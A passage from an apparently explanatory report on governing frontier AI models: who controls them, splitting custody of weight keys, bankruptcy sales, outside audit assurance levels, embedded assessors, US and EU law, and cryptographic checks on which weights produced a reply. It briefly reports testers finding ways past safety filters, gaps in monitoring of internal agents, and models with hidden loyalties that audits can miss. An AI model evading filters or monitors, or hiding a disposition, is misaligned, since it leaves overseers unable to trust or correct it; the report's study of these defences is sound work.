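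| Who can change these rules | Several groups acting together, with no outside party | OpenAI, but it needs California's consent to change their agreement | Zuckerberg, within company law |
| What happens when the founders go | The special share ends, the board staggers its elections and the trust stays | The foundation stays in control | Control may pass to whomever Zuckerberg chose |

One-person control has advantages. Outsiders know whom to blame, and a founder who can't be outvoted could hold back a profitable but dangerous model even if every investor objected. But that protection ends when the founder dies or gives up control. The US presidency has a public line of succession, while a company's users may not know who would inherit its founder's votes.

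### Directors who answer to nobody

Jesse Fried objects to the role that people he and Reiter call self-appointed mission guardians play at OpenAI and Anthropic. These guardians can override investors to protect a company's mission, but nobody elects them and they gain nothing by doing the job well. Fried and Reiter share the common worry that guardians will give in to founders, investors and staff who want profit, and add that guardians may also act so drastically that they damage their own cause.

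The main example is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it let a group of independent directors protect the brand's social mission and choose their own successors. In July 2021 these directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. Several American states sold their Unilever investments, and Unilever lost billions in market value. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the Israeli company the permanent right to sell the ice cream.

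Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in OpenAI's 2023 crisis. The board nearly destroyed the company, and several researchers regarded as especially concerned with safety later left to start competitors. The example is weaker if the board dismissed Altman over trust and not safety, because then the board wasn't trying to make OpenAI safer. Fried and Reiter's sample is also very small, with two failures among the three companies they found.

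They prefer a kill switch that lets investors dismiss the guardians. They think guardians who know they can be dismissed will be more careful, and they expect future companies to copy Anthropic. The switch would protect investors, but outsiders need a different safeguard. If a guardian refused to let a company release a dangerous but very profitable model, as the public would want, investors would have the strongest reason to use the switch.

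Outsiders should still take the objection seriously, because trustees who answer to nobody could neglect safety for years without consequence. A better remedy than investor control would be to require trustees to publish the reasons for their decisions and to let someone outside the company remove them for failing to do their job. California's agreement with OpenAI is a modest step towards that, since an elected official can enforce it.

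### The exchange whose founder had the only keys

All these rules determine who may give orders about a model, but somebody must also physically hold the weights and the keys that unlock them. If one person holds the only keys, the company has a severe key-person risk, and outsiders may be unable to check what the keys unlock.

In January 2019 QuadrigaCX, a large Canadian cryptocurrency exchange, announced that its founder, Gerald Cotten, had died in India the month before. His widow told a court that he alone had handled the customers' coins and that she could not find the passwords to his encrypted laptop. The exchange owed more than 76,000 customers about C$215 million, and it seemed that their money still existed but nobody could reach it.

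Accountants working for the court then traced the wallets that were supposed to hold the customers' bitcoin, and found that most had been empty since the previous April. In *QuadrigaCX: A Review by Staff of the Ontario Securities Commission* (2020), the regulator's staff concluded that Cotten had been running "an old-fashioned fraud wrapped in modern technology". He had opened accounts under false names, credited them with money that didn't exist and traded with his own customers, who lost about C$115 million as a result. He lost another C$28 million of their assets trading on other exchanges.

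Customers believed the story about lost keys because they had never been able to check whether Quadriga had the coins. Anyone can look up the balance of a bitcoin wallet, and its owner can prove control of it by signing a message, but Quadriga had not told its customers which wallets held their coins.

There is no sign that an AI developer has done anything similar. But if a company says that only its three most senior people can unlock the weights, outsiders are in the same position as Cotten's customers. The company could improve this by holding a drill in which other custodians restore an encrypted backup in front of witnesses, without the chief executive's help. The drill would show that the backup works and that no single death could make it useless, but not whether somebody had kept another copy. A secret copy matters more to outsiders than lost weights do, because it could hurt anyone,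 while losing the weights would mainly hurt the company.

### What the buyer of a failed company gets

Investors once valued Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, at more than $1 billion. Its founders left for Google in 2024 in a deal that also gave Google a licence to the company's existing models. The company later faced lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors and announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*.

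Character.AI planned to sell its assets, and 42 state attorneys general objected to including users' conversations in the sale, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*. In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, but the sale still needed a court's approval. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company promised that the service would keep running and that users' data would move with it, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

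A bankruptcy sale can transfer software, weights, data and a brand in one transaction. The seller's staff can go elsewhere, taking their knowledge of how the model misbehaves with them. Purely voluntary promises don't bind the buyer, so if one of the six companies that signed the White House commitment failed, its signature would not commit whoever bought its models.

An American bankruptcy court mainly tries to get creditors their money, and it can let a buyer take assets free of many earlier claims. Federal law provides for a consumer privacy ombudsman when a company wants to sell personal information in breach of its own privacy policy. No equivalent official checks whether the buyer of a powerful model can keep it secure or intends to use it acceptably. The government can block some foreign buyers on national security grounds, but it would have much less power to stop an American buyer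 who planned to slant an election chatbot.

The largest developers don't look close to failing. Mowshowitz calculates from the filing that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and was profitable. But it had committed to roughly $800 billion of computing costs, so its survival depends on continued growth. A weaker company is more likely to fail first, and $32 million is a very low price for a service that many people confide in.

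Models can also change hands without a bankruptcy or a sale. Google hired Character.AI's founders and licensed its models two years before the company failed. Microsoft made a similar deal in 2024 with Inflection, whose chief executive at the time, Mustafa Suleyman, now runs Microsoft AI. A rule covering only company sales would not have applied to either deal.

### Splitting a key among several people

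Threshold custody reduces dependence on one person by splitting a key among several holders. A chosen minimum number of them must act together to use it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way of doing this in *How to Share a Secret* (1979).

Suppose the secret is the number 7, and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The secret's owner draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis of a graph at 7, for example one that rises by 3 with each step to the right. Each person gets one point on the line: height 10 after one step, 13 after two and 16 after three. Any two people can draw the line through their points and read off the 7. Lines of every slope pass through a single point, so to one person alone the secret could be any number. Using a parabola instead of a line would require three people, because it takes three points to determine the curve. Real systems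 use the same idea with very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which a single point reveals nothing about the secret.

The internet has depended on shared custody since 2010. When a computer looks up a web address, a chain of digital signatures leading back to one root key can confirm that the answer is genuine. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet addresses, keeps copies of this key inside tamper-resistant machines at two sites, in California and Virginia. Each site has seven volunteers from around the world who hold the keys to safe-deposit boxes containing smart cards. Switching on the machine takes at least three cards. Another seven volunteers hold cards for recovering a backup, which takes five cards.

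About four times a year, ICANN holds a ceremony at which the volunteers unlock the machine and it signs the keys for the next few months. Staff follow a published script, outsiders can attend, and anyone can watch the video. Viewers can't inspect inside the machine, but they can see who was in the room and what they did, which is far more than they can learn from a developer's promise.

Even this careful system has not always been available when needed. In February 2020 a safe at the California site would not open, and ICANN postponed the ceremony while a locksmith drilled through the lock. Two months later the pandemic stopped most volunteers from travelling, so some sent their keys to ICANN's staff and watched remotely. This kept the internet's signatures valid, but for that ceremony the volunteers were an independent check only if the staff did nothing beyond what the cameras showed.

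### How many holders should have to agree

A high threshold makes misuse harder and makes it more likely that nobody can use the key at all. To see the trade-off, suppose that each holder has a 5% chance of being corrupt and a 10% chance of being unavailable when needed, and that the holders are independent of one another. These figures are imaginary. With any three of five, misuse requires at least three corrupt holders:

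> 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%

The 10 is the number of ways to pick three people out of five, and the 5 is the number of ways to pick four. The company loses the use of the key if at least three holders are unavailable, which has the same form:

> 10 × 0.10³ × 0.90² + 5 × 0.10⁴ × 0.90 + 0.10⁵ ≈ 0.86%

| Who must agree | Chance of misuse | Chance of loss |
|---|---|---|
| The only holder | 5% | 10% |
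| Any two of five | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| Any three of five | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| Any four of five | 0.003% | 8.1% |
| All five | 0.00003% | 41% |

Requiring three of five key holders makes both misuse and loss less likely than relying on a single holder. Requiring all five nearly eliminates misuse, but two times in five somebody is missing and the key is useless. Requiring four is better than requiring three only for someone who thinks misuse would be more than about 65 times as bad as loss. The public might well think so about dangerous weights, since it bears much of the harm from misuse and little of the harm from losing a model. The company bears that loss itself, so it has a reason to choose a lower threshold than outsiders would.

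Corrupt holders might misuse the key and also refuse to cooperate whenever the company legitimately needed it. If they refused, the chance of losing the key under a three-of-five scheme would rise from 0.86% to about 2.4%.

Most of the benefit comes from the holders' independence. If one founder secretly has all five pieces, the chances go back to 5% and 10%. If five employees who always obey the founder hold the pieces, the key may survive the founder's death, but the chance of misuse is still at least 5%. Even a 1% chance that a single threat, order or friendship sways all five holders would raise the chance of misuse from 0.12% to about 1.1%.

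An outsider should therefore ask who chose the holders, who pays them and who can replace them before asking how many there are. Five holders from the company's own management provide much less assurance than three from organisations that would willingly expose each other's misconduct.

### Weights that are already running

Splitting a storage key among several holders protects an encrypted copy of the weights. But chips need the weights in their working memory to run the model, and in ordinary systems the weights are unencrypted there. A popular model runs on thousands of machines day and night. Once the key holders have unlocked the weights for those machines, the company doesn't need the holders again until the machines restart or it installs a new model.

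An engineer who controls the servers can therefore send the model instructions, change its system prompt or perhaps copy the weights without asking any of the five holders. The holders also can't take the weights back by withdrawing their pieces. The root key avoids this problem because its machine signs a small file a few times a year and never has to release the key. The same arrangement would make a model very secure but unusable, because three people would have to travel to Virginia before it could answer questions.

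Threshold custody works better for rare steps, such as restoring a backup, moving weights to another company or unlocking an old version that lacks safeguards. Secure hardware could extend its use somewhat by releasing a key only to a machine that proves it is running approved software. The key holders would then control which software runs the model, but not how people use the model.

### Giving a copy or a veto to someone else

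Business customers have long protected themselves against a software supplier's failure by having its code put in escrow. The supplier deposits a copy with a neutral company, which gives it to the customer if an agreed event occurs, such as the supplier's bankruptcy. A hospital can then keep its records system running after the firm that wrote it closes.

Escrow would help AI customers in the same way, but it fits powerful models poorly. Besides the weights, the recipient would need computers, engineers and a plan for correcting faults. Every extra copy is another target for thieves and insiders, although splitting its encryption key would reduce the danger. An escrow company also answers to the people who signed the contract. If the developer and its largest customer agreed to give the customer the weights, the escrow company would normally have to comply, whatever the public thought of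 the customer.

If a model is dangerous enough, destroying its weights might be better than passing them on. The law would have to settle when to do this before the company failed, because at that point the weights might be its most valuable asset and its creditors would fight to sell them.

An outside custodian can have a veto without having a copy of the model. The developer could need the custodian's approval before it trained a more capable model, released one or sold its weights, but the custodian could not run the model. The developer could still correct faults, as long as repairs and emergency shutdowns didn't need approval. Companies would probably complain about delays, with some justification, because the custodian would have reason to be too cautious if it was blamed for approving harmful releases but not for blocking useful ones.

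*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines what safeguards the United States would need if it brought the development of human-level AI under direct government control, but does not recommend doing so. Congress would give a board of technical experts legal power to approve or veto key decisions, particularly training new models and giving AI systems more permissions. Technical staff as well as leaders could start an emergency pause. Employees who disagreed could put their case anonymously through a representative, in a process that had to reach a decision.

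A public board would answer to elected politicians, so it would have a better claim to decide for everyone than a company's trustees have. But much would depend on who appointed its members. If the president could dismiss them at will, they would restrain the engineers but not the president, who would also command the police and armed forces. Hastings-Woodhouse includes internal power grabs among the crises the project should plan for. The experts would also probably come from the AI companies and might hope to return to them.

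An international custodian would avoid giving that power to one government. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed that one international institution do the most advanced AI development while its members banned it everywhere else. Such an institution would answer to its member governments, including some that their own people can't hold to account. The government of whichever country housed its computers could also seize them.

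In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority own the world's dangerous atomic materials, but it planned to keep its own bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union refused, partly because it expected the United States and its allies to dominate the authority. Governments that shared the pieces of a key to AI weights would face the same suspicion. If any three of five governments could combine their pieces to unlock the weights, three allies could do so without the consent of the other two.

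A custodian with a narrower job would be easier to trust. A developer could, for example, give a public body one piece of a key, without which the model's weights could not be transferred to a new owner. The public body could not run or change the model, and a thief who bribed its staff would get nothing usable. The body could refuse a buyer like the one who wanted to slant the election chatbot, but it would have to defend the refusal in court if the creditors objected.

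## What can outside auditors establish?

A trustee who can dismiss a company's directors, or a public body that can block the sale of its models, needs good information to use that power well. If all of that information comes from the company's managers, they can make a problem look smaller than it is. An outside audit could give trustees, governments and the public more reliable information.

### What an audit adds to a published report

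A company's safety report can be long and honest and still leave readers unable to judge the company, because the company chooses what goes in and has good reasons to leave some things out. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that publishing details of a company's defences against insiders could show a malicious insider how to evade them. They recommend sending those details to regulators in a confidential annex.

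An auditor can read confidential details and publish a conclusion about them. An audit therefore adds facts that the company doesn't publish and the judgement of somebody who doesn't work there. That judgement matters even when the facts are public, because few readers can tell a demanding test of an AI model from an easy one.

Outside testers with access to companies' internal systems have already found problems. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI let British and American government testers examine non-public versions of their safety filters. The testers found several ways past the filters, and the companies used these findings to strengthen the filters. METR also found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents (*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*,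 October 2026).

### Four levels of assurance

How much an audit can establish depends on what the auditor gets to see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this clear to readers ("frontier" refers to the most capable AI systems). Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in more auditing, but they openly acknowledge that the cheaper audits can establish little.

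| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | Time and rough cost | Example of a conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Several versions of one system, used from outside, plus an organisation chart and written statements | Most of what the company states | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Three weeks of tests produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack |
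| AAL-2 | Some of the inner workings of key systems, samples of training records, past incidents, safety documents and staff interviews | That the samples are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving anyone | Months; $1 million or more | The company's own tests hold up, and it followed its release procedure |
| AAL-3 | Every model in full, the training data, and any system, process or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several years; several million dollars a year | The company did no large training run in secret |
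| AAL-4 | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, hardware tests and unannounced inspections by independent teams | That nobody has invented an unknown way to cheat or broken well-studied cryptography | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them |

An AAL-1 auditor sends messages to the system and studies the replies, both with the safety filters on and with them off. This can reveal that a model can write working attack code. An AAL-2 auditor also repeats some of the company's tests, asks staff how they make decisions in practice, and checks that customers get the same model the auditor examined. These checks should expose carelessness and cherry-picked results.

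An AAL-1 or AAL-2 audit won't reliably catch a company that lies. An AAL-3 auditor can look anywhere and keeps watching for years, so a company would struggle to hide a large training run. But Brundage and colleagues concede that a very sceptical outsider wouldn't rely on an AAL-3 audit when the stakes were very high. AAL-4 is meant to give rival countries enough confidence to trust a treaty, and it depends partly on evidence that machines can check.

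A narrow audit can also give a misleading picture of the company, even if its findings are accurate. Auditors might find a public chatbot well controlled but never examine an internal model with wider permissions or a custom copy in a customer's data centre. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to assess the whole company, including its computers and how its managers make decisions.

In January 2026 they thought AAL-1 was already achievable and AAL-2 could be by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in it. With heavy investment, they tentatively thought AAL-3 could be achievable by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading companies.

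No publicly documented audit appears to have fully reached AAL-2. METR's staff have worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, with better access in some respects than AAL-1 requires. But they stayed for only days or weeks, and each time they examined only a small part of the company's work.

### How far audits reach the four conditions

Auditors are best equipped to examine whether a model obeys. They can test whether it follows instructions and stops when told to, and they can read the records of times it didn't. They can still miss a hidden disposition, as the experiments with secret loyalties showed.

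To check authority, an auditor has to compare the company's rules with what its staff do. At AAL-1 the auditor mostly has the organisation chart and the company's word. An AAL-2 auditor of the election chatbot could discover that one engineer, acting alone, can change its system prompt, which would be a valuable warning. But if the engineer added the slanted line a week after the auditor left, only continuous monitoring of the prompt would catch it. AAL-2 includes a little continuous monitoring, and AAL-3 includes much more.

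Whether a purpose is acceptable is harder to establish because the auditor needs a standard to judge by. Brundage and colleagues would measure a company against its own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. If the chief executive approved the slanted line and none of these standards forbids it, the chatbot passes. The auditor can establish who approved the line and what it does, but voters have to decide whether that is acceptable, and they can do so only if the auditor may publish the findings.

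An audit can show how easily a new owner could remove a company's current safeguards, but it can't establish whether that owner will be trustworthy. Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to state the conditions it depends on, and to lapse or drop to a lower level when any of those conditions changes. A change of owner or chief executive should count.

### The evidence an auditor should ask for

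Two April 2026 proposals for reporting on internal deployment list much of the evidence an auditor would need. Delaney and colleagues sort the evidence about insiders into means, motive and opportunity. Means covers how much more harm an employee could do with an internal model than with a public one. Motive covers vetting and past security violations, and opportunity covers who has access and what would stop or record misuse.

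Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose roughly how many employees can use their internal models and how senior those employees are. They also ask developers to report what share of changes to the training pipeline (the software and data that produce new models) is reviewed by a human expert.

Both lists focus on employees and models. They don't cover who can override the rules or who would take over the models if the company changed hands, so the table below adds evidence on those two questions.

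| Question | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| What could an insider do? | Numbers of people at each level of access, vetting procedures, security violations, and logs of how staff use internal models, including versions without safeguards |
| Can an executive override the rules? | A list of everyone who can bypass each control, a record of every exception, and a trial in which an executive's account attempts a forbidden step |
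| Who can change a model's training? | The share of changes that experts review, how they review them, and records that connect the approved changes to the finished weights |
| What happens if leaders or owners change? | The charter, trust agreements and licences, a list of everyone who holds a copy of the weights or a piece of a key, and a witnessed drill in which they restore a backup |

If the record of exceptions is empty after a busy year, the leaders may have made no exceptions, or nobody may have written them down. Private interviews with the staff who run the controls could help an auditor tell which.

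### Assessors who work inside the company

An auditor who receives a folder of documents can ask only about what is in it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, September 2026) proposes giving independent assessors roughly the same access as a company's own safety staff, usually in its offices. The assessors could use internal systems, read messages and incident reports, attend meetings and follow up anything odd. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

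Under the proposal, assessors would begin by examining how the company monitors its internal AI agents, what restrictions it places on them, and whether its models behave as intended throughout their development. They would work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every three months. The company could remove narrowly defined sensitive information but not embarrassing findings, and the assessors would state whether any deletion affected their conclusions. The company would then publish which recommendations it planned to adopt and report on its progress.

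The idea grew out of two short trials. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, staff from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Working inside a company helps assessors, but it doesn't guarantee that they see everything.

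Dario Amodei has since committed Anthropic to hosting assessors on an ongoing basis, and Sam Altman has promised independent evaluators employee-like access at OpenAI. Elon Musk and Satya Nadella have expressed general support. These are also promises, but they are unusually easy for outsiders to check, because the assessors can report whether they were given access and what they were allowed to see.

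The three subjects assessors would start with mostly concern obedience, but Charnock and colleagues suggest that assessors could later examine other matters, such as the protection of model weights. Under their proposal, assessors would report serious or unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's trust. Reporting to the board might work well if an engineering team had been careless, but not if the chief executive were the problem and controlled the board. Charnock and colleagues want the worst unresolved cases to go to a government body as the practice matures, but assessors who suspected the chief executive would need that route from the start.

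### What the law requires

At the end of 2026, American law on frontier AI consisted mainly of disclosure rules, which require a company to state something but don't require anyone else to check whether it is true.

| Where | What developers have to disclose | What somebody else checks |
|---|---|---|
| California | A public plan for managing catastrophic risk, summaries of internal-use risks for the state, normally every three months, and serious incidents within 15 days | No compulsory audit |
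| Illinois, in stages from 2027 | A similar public plan, and serious incidents within 72 hours | An independent auditor checks compliance every year from 2028 |
| European Union, for companies that signed its code | Reports to the EU's AI Office on how they use and protect their models, and serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | Independent evaluators test the models, with some exceptions |
| US federal government | Security incidents, on the AI task force's demand | Auditors whom six companies have volunteered to hire |

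California's law, SB 53, covers risks from both internal deployment and public products. But each company writes its own plan, and Delaney and colleagues note that the law sets no minimum standard for it. The law firm Akerman observed in June that neither California nor New York, whose RAISE Act is nearly identical, had a clear way to verify that a developer was following its plan. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), defends the approach as a way to gather evidence before writing stricter rules, but recommends that California strengthen its system for evaluating developers.

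California's SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September, requires a state agency to set criteria for independent verifiers by 2028. No developer has to hire one, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). But if somebody sues over harm from an AI system, a completed audit will be relevant evidence, though not proof, so companies have some reason to pay for one. A companion law, AB 1405, requires anyone offering AI audits to register with the state, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

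Illinois went further in July by making audits compulsory for large developers. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, explain that the auditor must describe each way the company fell short of the Act. The company must then publish the report within 30 days, with redactions. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted version. Developers must also update a filing with the state when ownership of a model changes, but the Act does not let officials refuse a new owner.

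The Illinois audit will still leave out much of what worries outsiders. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk that a single incident of certain kinds will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A chatbot that gave slanted answers about an election would not qualify, and the definition also excludes any risk from the federal government's lawful activity.

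The EU's rules provide for more verification. Its AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce the risks of their most powerful models, and a code of practice sets out one way to comply. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test their models, unless, for example, they have searched properly and found no such evaluators. The European Commission can also evaluate models itself. But the code binds only its signatories, and Meta declined to sign in 2025. The detailed reports go to the AI Office, so the public may see only a summary.

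Federal policy in the United States has almost the opposite weakness to California's. The White House commitment provides for auditors, but nobody has to publish their findings. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the commitment says it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law. The government has also prepared a voluntary framework for vetting models before release. It has no plans to publish the framework, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a House bill from July, proposed federal oversight of frontier AI.

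### Auditors who depend on the company

If a company can replace its auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. The company might also steer the auditor towards its best-run product, or end the audit when the questions become awkward.

California and Illinois both forbid payment that depends on the auditor's findings, according to the text of SB 813 and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). But an auditor may still expect a favourable report to bring more work, as Brundage and colleagues observe, so for AAL-3 they want someone other than the audited company to pay. Illinois already lets a state agency divide its administrative costs among the large developers. A similar levy could pay for auditors assigned by a public body, so that developers could not choose lenient ones.

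Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own tests and widen an inquiry when they find something unexpected, so that the company can't control the scope. The final report would list everything the auditors left out and why, including any access the company refused. If the company refused without a good reason, the auditors would assume the worst about whatever they couldn't see.

Contracts can also limit a company's freedom to end an audit early, and a legal duty to complete the audit can limit it further. The Illinois penalties are small, however. A first violation carries a fine of up to $1 million, about the cost of an AAL-2 audit, and each later violation up to $3 million. A company with something serious to hide might prefer to pay the fine, though the missing report would at least be a warning to the public.

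Auditors can also come to share the outlook of the companies they examine, especially in a field with so few experts. Among the contributors to the Carnegie report, one writer has since joined Anthropic and one adviser has joined OpenAI. These moves show that people go between judging these companies and working for them, though they don't suggest that either person was biased. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for moves in both directions and public registers of financial ties. They also want to stop audit firms from selling consulting to the companies they audit, or from depending on one client for much of their income.

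Financial auditing shows why reputation and limits on income from any one client may not be enough. Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, approved the accounts of the energy company Enron for years before Enron collapsed in 2001. Transparency Coalition uses the case to show that a single fraud can destroy an auditor. Andersen did collapse, but that danger had not prevented the audit failure. Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, about half of it for work other than auditing. This was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so a rule that no client may supply more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's income, as some professions have, would not have limited the fees.

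Congress responded in 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors' work and can bar them from auditing public companies. Brundage and colleagues want an equivalent for AI. Such a body could notice when an auditor had approved several companies that later had serious incidents. No single client or reader is well placed to see that pattern.

### Findings that go out of date

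A company can change its model, prompt or filters the day after an audit ends. Suppose, for illustration, that each week brings a 2% chance of a change that makes the auditor's conclusion wrong. The conclusion would then have about a 77% chance of still holding after three months and about a 35% chance after a year. An annual audit like the one in Illinois could therefore be out of date for much of the time that people relied on it.

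Brundage and colleagues propose timing each check according to how fast its subject changes. Auditors would examine matters that change slowly, such as how the board works, once or twice a year. A new model or a serious incident would prompt a separate review, and automated tools would monitor settings that can change at any time. But Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them, so even a recent audit may rely on outdated tests.

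### Letting outsiders in without creating new insiders

Auditors with deep access add to the number of insiders, as extra guards do at a nuclear site. If a company lets in a dozen assessors, a foreign intelligence service has a dozen more people it could try to recruit.

Other industries have ways to reduce this danger. When one company considers buying another, a small "clean team" may study the confidential records in a closed room and pass on only its conclusions. AI auditors could work on the developer's premises or on devices it monitors. Different auditors could handle different subjects, so that none saw everything. Charnock and colleagues add vetting, supervision and limits on what auditors may take away. A company could use some of these measures to obstruct an audit, so it is better to agree on them before the audit starts.

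Employees who help auditors need clear rules too. Written terms on what staff could tell METR might have prevented OpenAI's dispute with Tomek Korbak, and would have helped protect the company's secrets.

Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret from the company, which could otherwise train its model to pass them. Brundage and colleagues want secure test environments in which auditors can't remove the model and the company can't watch or influence the tests. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried such a system, using protected areas inside Nvidia chips to keep each side's secrets from the other, but only with small models that were not in commercial use.

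## What can cryptography and secure hardware prove?

An auditor who checks a company's secrets also has to see them, so every audit creates another possible leak. For some checks, a company can avoid this problem by using cryptography or specially designed chips, which let outsiders confirm one fact, such as which model wrote a reply, without seeing the model. Arms-control researchers have worked on a similar problem with nuclear warheads.

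### Comparing warheads without looking inside

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) recount in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that inspectors told the two missiles apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. A treaty on dismantling warheads would need a much finer measurement to show that a country wasn't handing over fakes, but that measurement could also reveal how the warhead works.

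A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) explains the idea with marbles. Alice has two bags containing the same number of marbles, and wants to prove this to Bob without revealing the number. For each of ten pairs of buckets, she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts the marbles in each bucket. If every pair matches, Alice empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts the totals.

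If the totals are equal, the two bags held the same number of marbles. Bob still can't work out how many that was, because he never learned how many marbles the last two buckets already held. Alice could rig one pair of buckets, but she would get away with it only if Bob happened to leave that pair until last.

The version published in *Nature*, *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), uses neutrons instead of marbles. The host country secretly loads two sets of detectors with the "negative" of the image a genuine warhead would produce. The inspector randomly chooses which set goes behind a reference warhead and which behind the warhead under test. Neutrons passing through a genuine warhead fill in the negative and leave a blank, while a fake leaves a pattern.

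The host could prepare a different negative to suit the fake, but half the time the inspector would put it behind the wrong object. According to Glaser (2015), the inspector would be 50% confident after one round and 95% confident after five. In the 2012 simulations, the method detected the removal of 800 grams of plutonium. Sébastien Philippe and colleagues later made the comparison work in a laboratory, according to Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging*.

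The method shows only that two objects match, so the inspector needs a reference warhead known to be real. Checks on AI models have the same weakness.

### Six tools for one model

The company behind the election chatbot could use six tools to try to convince voters that nobody has tampered with the chatbot. The tools cover the model's history from training to the reply on a voter's screen.

| Tool | What goes in | What an outsider can learn | Whom or what the outsider has to trust |
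|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | The weight files | Whether two sets of weights are identical | Whoever compares the files with the hash |
| Public log | Each new hash and its date | What the company registered, and when | Independent parties who keep copies of the log |
| Attestation | The software and weights on a secure machine | What the machine loaded | The chipmaker, and anyone who can physically reach the machine |
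| Recomputation | The weights, the conversation and the random numbers used | Whether those weights would have produced the reply | A checker who holds the weights |
| Proof of output | The reply and a cryptographic proof | That the registered weights produced the reply | The mathematics and the checking program |
| Proof of training | The data, the training program and saved stages of the model | Whether the recorded steps lead to the final weights | A checker who sees the data, or the mathematics |

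### Registering the weights

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, called its fingerprint. Changing a single digit anywhere in the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same fingerprint. The company can publish a hash of its weights to commit itself to those weights without revealing them. Hashing even a very large model takes minutes.

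The company should also register the system prompt, but a plain hash might not keep it secret. A prompt is short, so a journalist could guess likely wordings and hash each one until one matched. Adding a long random number to the text before hashing prevents this.

A hash doesn't show that the company is using the registered weights. Even storing the same weights in a slightly different number format changes the hash completely. A company that updates its model often will therefore publish many hashes, and outsiders need a reliable list of them.

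An append-only public log can provide a record that outsiders can check. The web already relies on such logs. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that vouched for the identity of websites, and issued false certificates for Google and other sites. Google's engineers then developed Certificate Transparency, under which the companies that issue certificates record them in public logs. Browsers such as Chrome reject certificates that lack evidence of logging.

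The log's operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single number, the root, represents the whole log. Anyone holding the root can confirm that a log of a million entries contains a particular entry by checking about 20 hashes. Nobody can remove or alter an old entry without changing the root.

The operator could still show one log to voters and another to regulators. Independent organisations can catch this if several of them compare the roots they receive. But they can't detect a model that the company leaves out of the log.

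For the election chatbot, a log is most useful if the chatbot's servers or users' apps reject unregistered prompts. The engineer who adds a line would then leave a dated entry, though the log would hide the wording. If the chief executive approved the line, voters could still see that the prompt had changed three weeks before the election and ask why.

### What the machine loaded

Attestation is a signed statement from secure hardware about which software is running on it. The chipmaker puts a secret key in each secure chip. As the machine starts, it hashes each piece of software it loads, and the chip signs the results together with a random number that an outsider just sent. The random number stops the company from replaying an old statement. The outsider checks that the chipmaker has vouched for the key, then compares the hashes with the public log.

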